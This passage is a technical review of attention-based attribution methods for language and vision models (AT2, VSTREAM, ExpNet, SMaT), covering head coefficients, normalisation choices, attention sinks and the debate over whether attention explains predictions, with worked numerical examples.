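The learned coefficients also differ between models. In Phi, the largest are concentrated in the middle layers, whereas in Llama and DeepSeek they are spread more evenly across the layers, so no rule that picks the same layers for every model would match all three.

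AT2 performed similarly whether its training examples came from the task under test or from a general collection. For Llama and Phi, the general collection was Dolly 15k, a set of varied instructions. For DeepSeek, it was AGIEval, a set of law, logic and mathematics problems. Training always used single tokens as sources, but the coefficients also worked well when the sources were whole sentences. This is somewhat surprising, because masking half the tokens at random badly damages the text, while masking whole sentences leaves the remaining sentences readable.

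AT2's clearest advantage is speed. Fast implementations of attention do not store the attention matrices, so AT2 must recalculate the relevant attention weights from the model's saved vectors. Even so, it took less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of one backward pass for Llama on HotpotQA. A separate surrogate model needs at least 32 forward passes for similar quality.

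Each question in the HotpotQA dataset requires facts from two passages, which appear among irrelevant ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored the passages using AT2, with coefficients learned from HotpotQA's own training examples. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with separate surrogate models based on 32 masked versions. The scores therefore help find relevant passages, though a passage can be relevant to the question without having influenced the model's first answer.

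### Later tests of the same idea

The most detailed figures come from VSTREAM, a successor for models that reason about images (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*). It uses image regions in place of tokens and learns one coefficient per head with the same correlation loss. It averages the attention over a region's tokens instead of summing it, so large regions do not score higher merely because of their size. The table gives averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five kinds of task.

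| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | .31 | .10 | .010 |
| Average attention | .40 | .29 | .020 |
| Gradient of the input | .64 | .76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | .71 | .89 | 2.60 |
| TAM, which uses the model's internal activations | .69 | .99 | 1.90 |
| VSTREAM | .72 | 1.00 | .024 |

Average attention and VSTREAM use the same attention weights, so the gap between them comes from learning how much to weight each head. On three other models, VSTREAM had an LDS of .70, while average attention had .40 or .41. VSTREAM's lead over AttnLRP and TAM is too small to matter, but VSTREAM is about 100 times as fast as AttnLRP.

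Random scores would have an LDS near zero if they were equally likely to be positive or negative. They probably reached .31 because they were all positive. Their sum then grows with the number of visible regions, and the probability of the original answer usually does too. Equal scores did well in the "not good" example for the same reason. Average attention's LDS of .40 is only .09 higher than that of random scores.

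Kang and colleagues found weaker transfer between tasks than AT2's tests suggest. Coefficients learned from one kind of task had an LDS of .70 to .74 on new examples of that task and .53 to .65 on the other four. The top-5 drop was .78 to .86 on the same task and .48 to .72 on the others. Transferred coefficients still did clearly better than average attention, and training on a mixture of all five tasks restored the full LDS. Varied training data may explain why AT2's general coefficients worked so well.

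The amount of data matters less. With 1,000 examples, VSTREAM reached more than 90 per cent of its best LDS, and it stopped improving at about 2,000, the number that AT2 uses. It is unclear which layers VSTREAM uses, because the main text describes coefficients for every layer while an appendix describes attention from the last layer only.

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, tested how well AT2 and other attention-based methods find the documents that support a statement. These are not always the documents that influenced the model, because it may already have learned a fact and barely use the document that confirms it. On six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, AT2 beat ICR, which ranks documents by attention, in almost all cases.

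On datasets outside the main benchmark, attention-based citations improved on the model's own citations by at least 10 per cent on average, in relative terms. They partly failed when an answer required complex reasoning or was just "yes" or "no". They worked better on Llama than on Qwen models, and improved when Buchmann and Gurevych masked the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. How useful AT2 is for producing citations therefore depends on the model and the question.

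One measure is not enough to show which method is best. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compares ContextCite, which fits a separate surrogate model to each text, with AttriBot, which estimates the effect of removing one source at a time. ContextCite had the highest LDS on two question-answering datasets, and AttriBot had the largest drop after removing the top source. Each did best on the measure closest to its own design. AT2 and VSTREAM beat average attention on both measures, which is stronger evidence than a lead on only one.

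### ExpNet and marked words

ExpNet, which George Mihaila introduced in *Learning to Explain*, does not use the model's output as its target at all. Its inputs are each token's 24 attention weights from and to [CLS] in the last layer of BERT-base, which a small network turns into a probability that the token is important:

h = max(0, W₁f + b₁)

importance = σ(w₂ · h + b₂)

Here f holds the 24 weights, h has 16 entries, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The network has 417 learned parameters, and BERT itself does not change.

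The training targets are the words that an annotator marked as the reasons for the correct label. Most words are unmarked, so an ordinary loss would mostly reward the network for recognising obvious filler. Mihaila uses the *focal loss*, which multiplies each token's usual loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for that token. This factor is .01 at p = .9 and .25 at p = .5, so uncertain tokens count for more.

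ExpNet was tested on three tasks: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). For each test, it trained on two tasks and explained a BERT classifier on the third. *Precision* is the share of the words ExpNet selected that people had also marked, and *recall* is the share of the marked words that ExpNet selected. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table compares ExpNet with the best of 12 existing methods on each task, which was Chefer and colleagues' rule for SST-2 and Grad-CAM for the other two.

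| Test task | Baseline precision | Baseline recall | Baseline F1 | ExpNet precision | ExpNet recall | ExpNet F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | .391 | .316 | .350 | .285 | .660 | .398 |
| CoLA | .216 | .987 | .356 | .349 | .707 | .468 |
| HateXplain | .521 | .320 | .396 | .466 | .478 | .473 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 on every task, although it was not trained on marked examples from the task it was tested on. The baselines were not trained on marked words at all. Averaging the last layer's attention scored .327, .353 and .362, so the comparison suggests that the separate heads contain information about human judgments that averaging loses.

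### How much of the lead comes from the cut-off

Computing F1 requires deciding how many words to select. ExpNet selected every word whose importance was above .5, or the top word if none was. The baselines always selected 3 words for SST-2, 15 for CoLA and 9 for HateXplain.

On CoLA, selecting a fixed number of words made the baseline scores almost meaningless. Several baselines had a recall of exactly 1 and a precision of about .215, which comes from selecting nearly every word in the sentence. Doing that without an explanation method would give an F1 of 2 × .215 / 1.215 = .354, and all 12 existing methods scored between .323 and .356. Since 15 selected words contained on average at most 15 × .215 = 3.2 marked ones, a limit of about three words would have been more sensible. ExpNet's F1 of .468 shows that it did better than selecting everything, but not that it ranked words better than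 the other methods.

On SST-2, the difference was in the other direction. ExpNet selected almost three times as many words as the best baseline and was less precise. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of selected to marked words, which is 2.3 for ExpNet and 0.8 for the baseline. A baseline with a higher limit might have closed the gap.

Another doubt concerns the random baseline, whose printed F1 on CoLA is .387, higher than that of all 12 existing methods. Its precision is .388, but random selection should have a precision close to the share of marked words, which is about .21 judging by the other methods' results. The figures for CoLA and HateXplain may have been swapped. If so, random selection scored .387 on HateXplain and beat most of the existing methods there. Either way, ExpNet beat random selection, but some of the methods it outperformed did no better than chance.

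The AUC avoids the cut-off by comparing the order of the scores. ExpNet's AUC was above .7 on all three tasks but the highest only on SST-2. Some gradient-based methods did slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain. ExpNet therefore led consistently in F1 but not in AUC, so a user who wants a graded saliency map has less reason to prefer it than one who wants a short list of highlighted words.

### What ExpNet learned from

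Only HateXplain came with important words marked by people. For SST-2 and CoLA, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the important words used for training. Its best prompt for SST-2 had a precision of .58 and a recall of .77 against human marks, so people would not have chosen many of the words it labeled. For CoLA, precision was .85 and recall was .92.

The origin of the test labels for those two tasks is less clear. According to the main text, two people labelled the data independently, but an appendix describes two people checking a subset of the language model's choices. If the appendix is right, the training and test labels could share the language model's biases. The CoLA test set also has only 161 sentences, and ExpNet's F1 on it has a 95 per cent margin of ±.079.

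Mihaila trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT classified correctly. For these texts, the words that justify the correct label may also be the words BERT relied on. When BERT misclassifies a harmless post as hateful, no one has marked the words that led to the mistake, and ExpNet has not been trained to find them. Users often want explanations most for such mistakes.

Half of the network's 24 inputs are the last-layer weights that a word gives to [CLS]. These could not have affected BERT's prediction, because they change only that word's own final vector, which the classifier does not use. Yet the network matched human judgment on HateXplain best when Mihaila trained it on these 12 weights alone, with an F1 of .503, compared with .484 for the 12 weights that [CLS] gives to the words and .473 for all 24.

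These weights may reflect information that lower layers computed about each word, so they could still be useful clues. But ExpNet is not trained to distinguish the words BERT relied on from the words a person would highlight.

### A weighted sum or a network

Researchers can inspect AT2's rule. If a head's coefficient is 2, an extra 0.1 of attention from that head to a source adds 0.2 to the source's score, regardless of the other heads' attention. Researchers can also list the heads with the largest coefficients and look at what they attend to, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did with Phi.

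Such a list still needs careful interpretation. If two heads always assign the same attention weights, coefficients of 1 and 0, .5 and .5, or 3 and −2 all produce the same scores. A large coefficient may also compensate for a head that puts little attention on the sources.

In ExpNet, the effect of a head depends on the other heads. Each of the 16 hidden units outputs zero until its own weighted sum of the 24 inputs becomes positive. The network could therefore count attention from one head only when another head also attends to the token, which a weighted sum cannot do. However, no single number describes a head's contribution. With 417 parameters, one can calculate the output by hand, but there is no short rule to compare with what researchers know about particular heads.

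The available evidence does not show that the extra flexibility helps. Kang and colleagues tried deeper networks in place of VSTREAM's weighted sum and found that the sum was just as accurate with far fewer parameters. Mihaila compared different inputs but did not test a weighted sum of the same 24 weights, so ExpNet's results could come from keeping the heads separate, from training on marked words or from the hidden layer. Fitting a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum followed by σ, to the same labels would show how much the hidden layer adds.

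## How normalisation changes the scores

AT2's training doesn't depend on the scale of its scores, so they don't have to sum to 1. A method that reports a saliency distribution must normalise, which it can do within each head, on the head coefficients, or on the final scores. Each of these choices can change which word ranks first.

### Averaging weights or raw products

The general weighted sum averages the heads' attention weights, whereas SMaT averages their raw products and applies the softmax afterwards, which for a single row amounts to taking a geometric mean. To see why, let zₕ(j) be head h's raw product for token j in the query row, Aₕ(j) the resulting attention weight, and Zₕ the sum that the softmax divides by, so that exp(zₕ(j)) = Zₕ · Aₕ(j). If cₕ is the head's coefficient, the score of token j is proportional to

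exp(Σₕ cₕ zₕ(j)) = Πₕ (Zₕ · Aₕ(j))^cₕ

Zₕ is the same for every token in the row, so it cancels when the scores are rescaled to sum to 1. This leaves the product of the weights Aₕ(j), each raised to the power cₕ. When the coefficients cₕ sum to 1, this product is a weighted geometric mean.

The two kinds of mean can disagree about the most important word. The table combines two [CLS] rows from the "not good" example.

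| Row | [CLS] | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head a (coefficient .65) | .200 | .600 | .200 |
| Layer 2, head b (coefficient .35) | .100 | .100 | .800 |
| Arithmetic mean | .165 | .425 | .410 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | .196 | .399 | .405 |

The arithmetic and geometric means rank the two tokens differently because the first depends on differences between their weights and the second on ratios. Head a gives "not" .4 more weight than "good", and head b gives "good" .7 more than "not". The arithmetic mean ranks "not" higher because .65 × .4 = .26 is slightly more than .35 × .7 = .245. As ratios, head a gives "not" 3 times the weight of "good", and head b gives "good" 8 times the weight of "not". The geometric mean ranks "good" higher because 8 to the power .35 is slightly more than 3 to the power .65.

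When heads are combined with a geometric mean, a single head can pull a token's score down sharply. With two equally weighted heads, a token that gets .5 from one and .001 from the other has an arithmetic mean of .25 but a geometric mean of .022. A token that gets .1 from both has a mean of .1 under either rule, so it ranks below the first token by arithmetic mean and above it by geometric mean. Only a head with a coefficient of exactly zero has no effect on the score.

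Fernandes and colleagues' formula for SMaT also averages the raw products over the query rows, so a word that [CLS] attends to strongly can lose most of its score if other words give it little attention. In a text generator, the causal mask stops the first token from attending to any later token, so its row gives them all a weight of zero. A geometric mean over all rows would then put the whole score on the first token, as rollout does in very deep models. The models in the SMaT experiments had no causal mask.

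The printed formula also omits the division by √d. With 64-dimensional key vectors, as in BERT-base, the formula as printed would raise every weight to the eighth power before rescaling, and the geometric mean in the table would become about (.002, .472, .527). The omission may be shorthand, since the paper also leaves the division out of its general formula for attention.

Fernandes and colleagues don't compare the two kinds of mean. The arithmetic mean is closer to how a layer works. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so a word can contribute through one head even if another gives it no weight.

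### Turning learned numbers into head coefficients

SMaT learns one unrestricted number per head and converts these numbers into coefficients that sum to 1. Softmax is the usual choice for this step, but it never produces a zero, as Martins and Astudillo point out in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). Their alternative, sparsemax, returns the distribution closest to the original numbers in Euclidean distance.

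*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) gives a form of normalisation that is easy to calculate by hand. It subtracts a threshold τ from every number and replaces negative results with zero, with τ chosen so that the results sum to 1. For the numbers 1.0, .8, .1 and 0, keeping the top three would require τ = (1.9 − 1)/3 = .3, but .1 is below that threshold. Keeping the top two gives τ = (1.8 − 1)/2 = .4, so the coefficients are .6, .4, 0 and 0.

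A third function, 1.5-entmax, lies between the other two. Its formula, which Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, use for sparse attention, halves each number before subtracting the threshold and squares the result:

coefficient = max(0, z/2 − τ)²

All three functions belong to one family. According to *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), softmax and sparsemax differ only in the entropy measure they use to reward spreading the weight.

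| Function | 1.0, .8, .1, 0 | The same numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | .386, .316, .157, .142 | .507, .340, .084, .069 |
| 1.5-entmax | .509, .376, .069, .046 | .640, .360, 0, 0 |
| Sparsemax | .6, .4, 0, 0 | .7, .3, 0, 0 |

Fernandes and colleagues compared these functions in 2022 on the translation-quality task with 4,200 training examples. They also tried unnormalised coefficients, which could be negative and have any sum. The figures are correlations between the students' and the teacher's quality estimates. Students without explanations reached .7719.

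| Explanation | Sparsemax | No normalisation | Softmax | 1.5-entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaT | .8630 | .8002 | .7439 | .7163 |
| All-layer mean | .8193 | .7781 | .7345 | .7152 |
| Last-layer mean | .7720 | .7768 | .7697 | .7807 |

With softmax or 1.5-entmax, SMaT's students did worse than students who had no explanations. But the all-layer mean, which has no coefficients to learn, also falls, so part of the effect probably comes from the student's own coefficients. The paper does not state which function the student used in each column.

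The number of heads may matter too. The model for this task has 144 heads, which start with equal coefficients of .0069. Adding .01 to one head's learned number raises its coefficient to .0169 with sparsemax, .0078 with 1.5-entmax and .0070 with softmax. Softmax therefore makes it hard to give a few heads most of the weight, so the student has to make the average of all 144 resemble the explanation. The choice of function made little difference in the last-layer condition, where the student can use only the 12 heads of its last layer.

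The same reasoning applies to the teacher's coefficients. SMaT improved on the all-layer mean by .044 with sparsemax but only .009 with softmax. One would expect such a small gain with softmax if the coefficients had barely moved from their starting values, but that does not explain why 1.5-entmax did worst.

With sparsemax, a head whose coefficient has reached zero gets no gradient, so it may stay excluded because of what happened early in training. The comparison also covers only one dataset, one model and one training size, with five students per setting, which is too little evidence to recommend sparsemax for head coefficients in general.

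### Why some tokens absorb attention

The final scores often include attention sinks, which carry too little information to explain anything. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists the usual ones: [CLS] and [SEP] in BERT, the first token and some delimiters in text generators, and background patches in vision transformers.

A common explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax forces every row of attention weights to sum to 1. When nothing is relevant to a token, the head must still assign its weight somewhere, and weight on a sink with a short value vector adds little to the head's output. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the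 text. The marker's value vector is the shortest in the text and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head has almost no effect unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

Barbero and colleagues argue that this also protects a model from mixing its tokens' vectors too much. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the start marker. Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that put, on average, more than 0.8 of their attention on the first token was 46 per cent with 8 billion parameters, 73 per cent with 70 billion and 78 per cent with 405 billion. Small models they trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

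Attention sinks don't all have the same cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to a particular set of components, but notes that other models have sinks despite lacking at least one of these components. This makes it hard to find sinks with a single test.

Su and colleagues describe a simple test for sinks that compares a token's column total with the average column total, and they give a factor of 1,000 as an example cut-off. Every row sums to 1, so the average column total is always 1 and no column total can exceed the number of tokens. With that cut-off, the test could never find a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, so short texts need a much lower one.

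### Removing special tokens and sinks

The usual remedy is to delete [CLS], the separators and any sinks from the list of scores and rescale the rest. This doesn't change the order of the remaining words, provided that it happens after the heads have been combined. Doing it separately for each head can reverse the order, as in this invented example with two equally weighted heads:

| | Sink | "not" | "good" |
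|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | .90 | .08 | .02 |
| Head B | .10 | .30 | .60 |
| Average the heads, then remove the sink | – | .38 | .62 |
| Remove the sink from each head, then average | – | .57 | .43 |

Head A is nearly idle, but rescaling its row multiplies its small weights by ten, so the extra weight it puts on "not" counts as much as the extra weight head B puts on "good". In Llama 3.1 405B, rescaling each head would multiply the weights on other tokens by more than five in most heads.

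For a geometric mean, the order of these steps makes no difference, because rescaling a row multiplies all of its weights by the same number. Either order gives the result that favours "not", at .59 to .41. Averaging raw products therefore always ignores how much of a head's attention went to the sink.

Sinks are worth removing because their attention overstates what they contribute, as the low contribution weight of the first token in Llama 3.1-8B showed. They also distort any measure of how concentrated an explanation is. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that the same model's attention has an average entropy of 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it. Attention spread evenly over about 3 and 14 tokens, respectively, would have these entropies.

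The most direct test comes from *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten image question-answering models from four families. Seven had strong sinks among the image tokens, which took between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image. The key vectors of these sinks point in nearly the same direction as the key of the main sink in the text. Comparing key directions separated sinks from other image tokens in all seven models, while tests based on the length of a token's vectors worked only for some model families.

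Zhang and colleagues then changed the sinks' keys so that they no longer pointed that way. In four of the seven models, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The image token with the most attention never lay on the object the question was about before the change, but afterwards it did in 16 to 72 per cent of images, depending on the model.

Cleaning the attention map also made it better for choosing which part of an image to enlarge. When a model became uncertain, the researchers enlarged the part with the most attention and showed it to the model again. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the enlarged part missed the object in 78 per cent of cases with the original map and 10 per cent with the cleaned one. Over 28 combinations of model and benchmark, enlarging raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points with the original map and 4.1 with the cleaned one.

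The attention taken from the sinks mostly went to the main text sink, not to the object. By contrast, deleting a sink from a list of scores and rescaling the rest divides the sink's share among the remaining words or patches. The new scores show how the rest of the attention was divided, but not where attention would have gone without the sink.

Removal does not work in the other three models, which are all versions of Gemma-4. In most of their layers, tokens can attend to only a limited number of preceding tokens, so the question can't attend to the text sink and some image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the output of their layers. Changing their keys altered the models' outputs and hardly cleaned up the map. Deleting these tokens from an explanation would hide something the model uses.

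The main sink can also matter. Barbero and colleagues trained a small language model on texts that always began with the same marker. Without the marker, the model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink. That token may be an ordinary word, so deleting it could remove part of the explanation.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reconciles these findings by distinguishing the sink token from the heads that attend to it. A model may depend on the token even if it could do without many of those heads. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes several methods for changing a model's behaviour through its sink, including one that adjusts how much attention each head pays to the first token.

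A fixed list of tokens to delete may also miss sinks. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in models that write by filling in masked words over several rounds, sinks move or disappear from one round to the next. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that when researchers mask the existing sinks in vision transformers, other tokens develop the same extreme values. This happens only when one intervenes in the model, because deleting a score after the model has finished can't create a new sink.

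For BERT classifiers, [CLS] needs separate treatment. In layer 2 of the "not good" example, head a puts .7 of its weight on [CLS], whose vector already contains information from both words through layer 1. Deleting that .7 ignores this information, and rescaling the remaining .3 hides the omission. Deleting punctuation is also risky, because in a test for grammatical errors, the error may be a comma.

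The safest practice is to combine the heads first, then remove the sinks and report what share of the total score they held. Rescaling the remaining scores to sum to 1 multiplies them by 3.3 if the sinks held 0.7 of the total, but by 50 if they held 0.98, which makes small accidental differences between words look important.

### Head maxima, word pieces and text length

Dividing each head's row by its largest weight also puts heads on a common scale, with a maximum of 1. This gives more influence to heads that spread their attention widely. In a 50-token text, a head that attends evenly to every token would give each a score of 1, for a total of 50, compared with a total of 1 for a head that puts all its weight on one token.

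When scores are divided by their maximum, a sink can also determine that maximum. In head A's row from the last table, the sink has the maximum of .90, so dividing by it gives "not" a score of .09. If the sink is removed first, "not" has the highest value in the row and gets a score of 1.

Tokenisers split rare words into pieces, whose scores can be added or averaged to give one score per word. Suppose "unwatchable" becomes three pieces with scores of .10, .15 and .05, and "film" is a single token with a score of .20. Adding the pieces' scores gives "unwatchable" .30 and ranks it first, while averaging them gives it .10 and ranks "film" first. Adding also keeps the total at 1, whereas averaged scores must be rescaled to sum to 1.

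When comparing with human marks, Fernandes and colleagues added the scores of each word's pieces. This makes sense if the score is meant to be the total attention a word receives, but it favours words with many pieces. If every token had the same score, a three-piece word would score three times as high as a one-piece word. Rare words tend to be split into more pieces, so if annotators also tend to mark rare words, adding the scores could raise the AUC for reasons unrelated to the model. Scoring each word by its number of pieces would be a simple baseline to check for this.

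Tokens in longer texts have lower scores on average, because the same total of 1 is shared among more of them. A score of .02 is average in a text of 50 tokens but ten times the average in a text of 500. To compare texts of different lengths, one can multiply each score by the number of tokens, so that 1 always means average. Zhang and colleagues measure image tokens this way and count a token outside the object as a sink if it gets at least 100 times the average. A fixed cut-off on the original scores, such as highlighting every word above .05, would select fewer words as texts get longer.

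### Forcing signed scores into a distribution

Some methods produce negative scores for words that count against a prediction, but a saliency distribution has no negative entries. In the AttCAT example, "not" scored .72 and "like" scored −.37. The table adds a third word with no effect and shows common ways of converting the three scores.

| Conversion | "not" | "like" | Word with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
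| Original scores | .72 | −.37 | 0 |
| Negative scores set to zero, then rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute values, rescaled | .66 | .34 | 0 |
| Softmax | .55 | .18 | .27 |
| Softmax after multiplying the scores by 10 | .999 | .000 | .001 |

Setting negative scores to zero makes "like" look irrelevant. Taking absolute values keeps the size of its score but removes the sign, so a reader would assume that "like" supports the prediction. Softmax ranks "like" below a word that has no effect, and gives the word with no effect more than a quarter of the total. The softmax result also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying them all by 10 changes the result, as the last row shows, even though the words' relative effects stay the same.

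Taking absolute values can undo a correction. In the earlier example where a comma's vector opposed that of "not", the contribution weights were −.67 and 1.67. Their absolute values, rescaled to sum to 1, are .29 and .71, the same shares that the vectors' lengths alone would give.

The conversion may also have affected the comparison between attention and gradients in the SMaT experiments. Fernandes and colleagues put the gradient-based scores through a softmax before giving them to students. If a text's scores all lie between −.01 and .01, the largest weight after the softmax is at most about 2 per cent larger than the smallest, so the student learns to attend to all tokens almost equally. On the translation task with 4,200 examples, gradient × input led to a correlation of .692, well below the .772 for students trained without explanations.

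The paper does not report the range of the gradient scores, so it is unclear how much of this loss comes from the softmax. Pruthi and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring tokens. Fernandes and colleagues left out this step, and they note that this might explain why the fixed methods did worse than in the earlier study. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the gradients themselves.

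## Does the combined distribution explain the prediction?

Correctly normalised scores can still misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions, and the early experiments used models much simpler than BERT.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed two conditions for treating attention as a faithful explanation. Its ranking of the tokens should correlate with other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions. To test the first condition, they compared attention with gradient × input and with *leave-one-out*, which removes one token at a time and records the change in the output. According to Lopardo and colleagues, neither condition held, because the correlations were weak and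 alternative attention weights could leave the output nearly unchanged.

The model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) reuses this design and describes it in detail. Each token gets a single attention weight, so there are no heads or layers to combine. The weight depends only on the network's vector for that token, not on a query.

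Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers and observed how the predictions changed. They concluded that attention noisily predicts a token's importance but isn't a reliable indicator of it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights but not the rest of the model, although a model learns both together. The altered weights might be ones that no trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to find alternative attention weights that fit the other parameters. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the alternatives found this way performed poorly in recurrent networks, which suggests that the original attention had learned something useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded only that the earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention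 for interpretation. They also distinguished between *an* explanation and *the* explanation, since several accounts of a prediction can be valid.

Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone should use attention when input saliency methods exist. Methods such as integrated gradients aim to measure how the input affects the output, whereas attention weights are an intermediate step in the calculation. This argument applies to any architecture, so it carries over to transformers more directly than the experiments do. But it holds only if saliency methods work well, and they often disagree with each other.

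The concern about mixed vectors also applies to transformers. An LSTM's vector for a word contains information from its neighbours, and a transformer mixes information between words in every layer. The result about alternative attention is harder to apply, because BERT-base has 144 attention matrices and changing one leaves the other 143 in place.

Lopardo and colleagues cite related findings for transformers on small, controlled tasks. Wen and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on sequences of correctly nested brackets and found that one layer's attention could be almost random while accuracy stayed high. Li and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer learning the topics of texts could come close to its best performance with uniform attention, because other parts of the model compensated. These results are a reason not to draw strong conclusions from one layer's attention, but they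 don't show that attention is uninformative in a full-sized language model.

### A model with one layer

Lopardo and colleagues approached the dispute using a classifier simple enough that they could compare attention with other explanations by formula. It has several heads but only one layer, with no residual connection or feed-forward network.

Let Aₕ(j) be the weight that head h gives to token j in the [CLS] row. The model multiplies the token's value vector by the head's output weights to get a single number, uₕ(j), which is positive if the token supports the class and negative if it counts against it. With H heads, the class score is

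f = (1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(j) · uₕ(j)

The explanations of token j are then:

- mean attention: (1/H) Σₕ Aₕ(j)
- maximum attention: maxₕ Aₕ(j)
- gradient × input: (1/H) Σₕ Aₕ(j) · [uₕ(j) + zₕ(j) · (uₕ(j) − fₕ)]
- LIME: about (3/(2H)) Σₕ [Aₕ(j) · uₕ(j) − A′ₕ(j) · u′ₕ(j)]

Here zₕ(j) is the raw product before the softmax, and fₕ is head h's own class score, Σⱼ Aₕ(j)uₕ(j). Multiplying Lopardo and colleagues' exact gradient by the token's input vector gives the third formula. LIME replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. A′ and u′ are the placeholder's attention and class effect in the same position. The LIME formula is an approximation for long texts in which every word is different.

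Both attention rules leave out u. If u is zero, the token contributes nothing to the score, however much attention it receives. The softmax also makes every Aₕ(j) positive, so neither rule can show that a token counts against the class.

Suppose a one-layer, one-head version of the "not good" classifier has the attention row (.2, .6, .2). The table shows explanations of its score for "negative", using invented values of u. The raw products are 0, 1.1 and 0, and the placeholder contributes nothing. The text is too short for the LIME formula to be accurate, so the LIME row only illustrates the calculation.

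| Measure | [CLS] | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .20 | .60 | .20 |
| Class effect u | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Contribution, attention × u | .20 | 1.20 | −.20 |
| Change in score if the weight becomes zero and the others are rescaled | .05 | −1.20 | .55 |
| Gradient × input | – | 1.73 | −.20 |
| LIME formula | – | 1.80 | −.30 |

[CLS] and "good" receive equal attention but have opposite effects. Lopardo and colleagues show a similar case with a real review. Every method they tried treated "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as negative. Only the two attention rules ranked "popular" first.

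The example also helps explain the experiments of 2019. The class score is .2 × 1 + .6 × 2 − .2 × 1 = 1.2. The attention row (.8, .2, 0) gives the same score, .8 × 1 + .2 × 2 = 1.2, even though [CLS] has the largest weight and "good" has none. For T tokens with positive weights, the weights can change in T − 2 directions while their sum and one class score stay fixed. Other weights that give the same score therefore almost always exist, which doesn't show that the original weights were irrelevant.

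The same reasoning applies to a transformer head. A BERT-base head outputs 64 numbers, so in a 500-token text at least 500 − 65 = 435 independent changes to one row of attention weights leave that head's output unchanged. Brunner and colleagues split attention weights into an *effective* part and a part that doesn't affect the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, because a trained model may never produce most of these alternative weights.

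If a token's weight is set to zero and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the score of a single head changes by A(j) · (f − u(j)) / (1 − A(j)). A token whose u(j) equals the head's overall score f therefore has no effect in this test, even if it receives most of the attention. This is nearly the case for [CLS] in the example, where removing its weight changes the score by only .05, compared with .55 for "good".

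### What one layer can't settle

The exact contribution weights each Aₕ(j) by uₕ(j), which differs between tokens. A method such as AT2 replaces uₕ(j) with one learned coefficient per head, the same for every token and text. This works well if a head has a similar effect on the answer whichever token it attends to. It fails for a head that attends to both "dreadful" and "superb", because no single coefficient has the right sign for both.

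In a deeper model, even the exact contribution would not be enough, because each position mixes several words, so u no longer describes just one. The feed-forward networks also keep the class score from being a simple sum. Lopardo and colleagues expect approximation errors to grow from layer to layer. Since their model has nothing to combine across layers, it can't show whether averaging layers is better than rollout or using the last layer.

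They ran one experiment on a deeper classifier, with six layers of six heads and 82.22 per cent accuracy on IMDB film reviews. For one negative review, the correlation between LIME's scores and the first layer's mean attention was −.424. Ignoring the signs of LIME's scores raised it to .672, so attention indicated fairly well which words mattered, but not which way they pushed the prediction. One review is very little evidence, and the comparison covers only the first layer.

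A mathematical guarantee can also apply to a quantity other than the model's prediction. *Shapley values* divide a total among contributors by averaging what each adds to every possible group. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved that attention weights are not Shapley values. Attention flow does produce them, at least within a layer, but the total it divides is the flow through a network of attention weights, not the model's probability. Eggen and colleagues note that, in general, Shapley values computed on a substitute for the model are only as faithful to the model as the substitute is.

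### Agreement between explanation methods

Several methods can rank the same words highest without having found the real reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace's first condition relies on such agreement as evidence, and so does evaluating rollout by its correlation with gradients. Neely and colleagues tested whether established methods agree well enough to serve as a standard.

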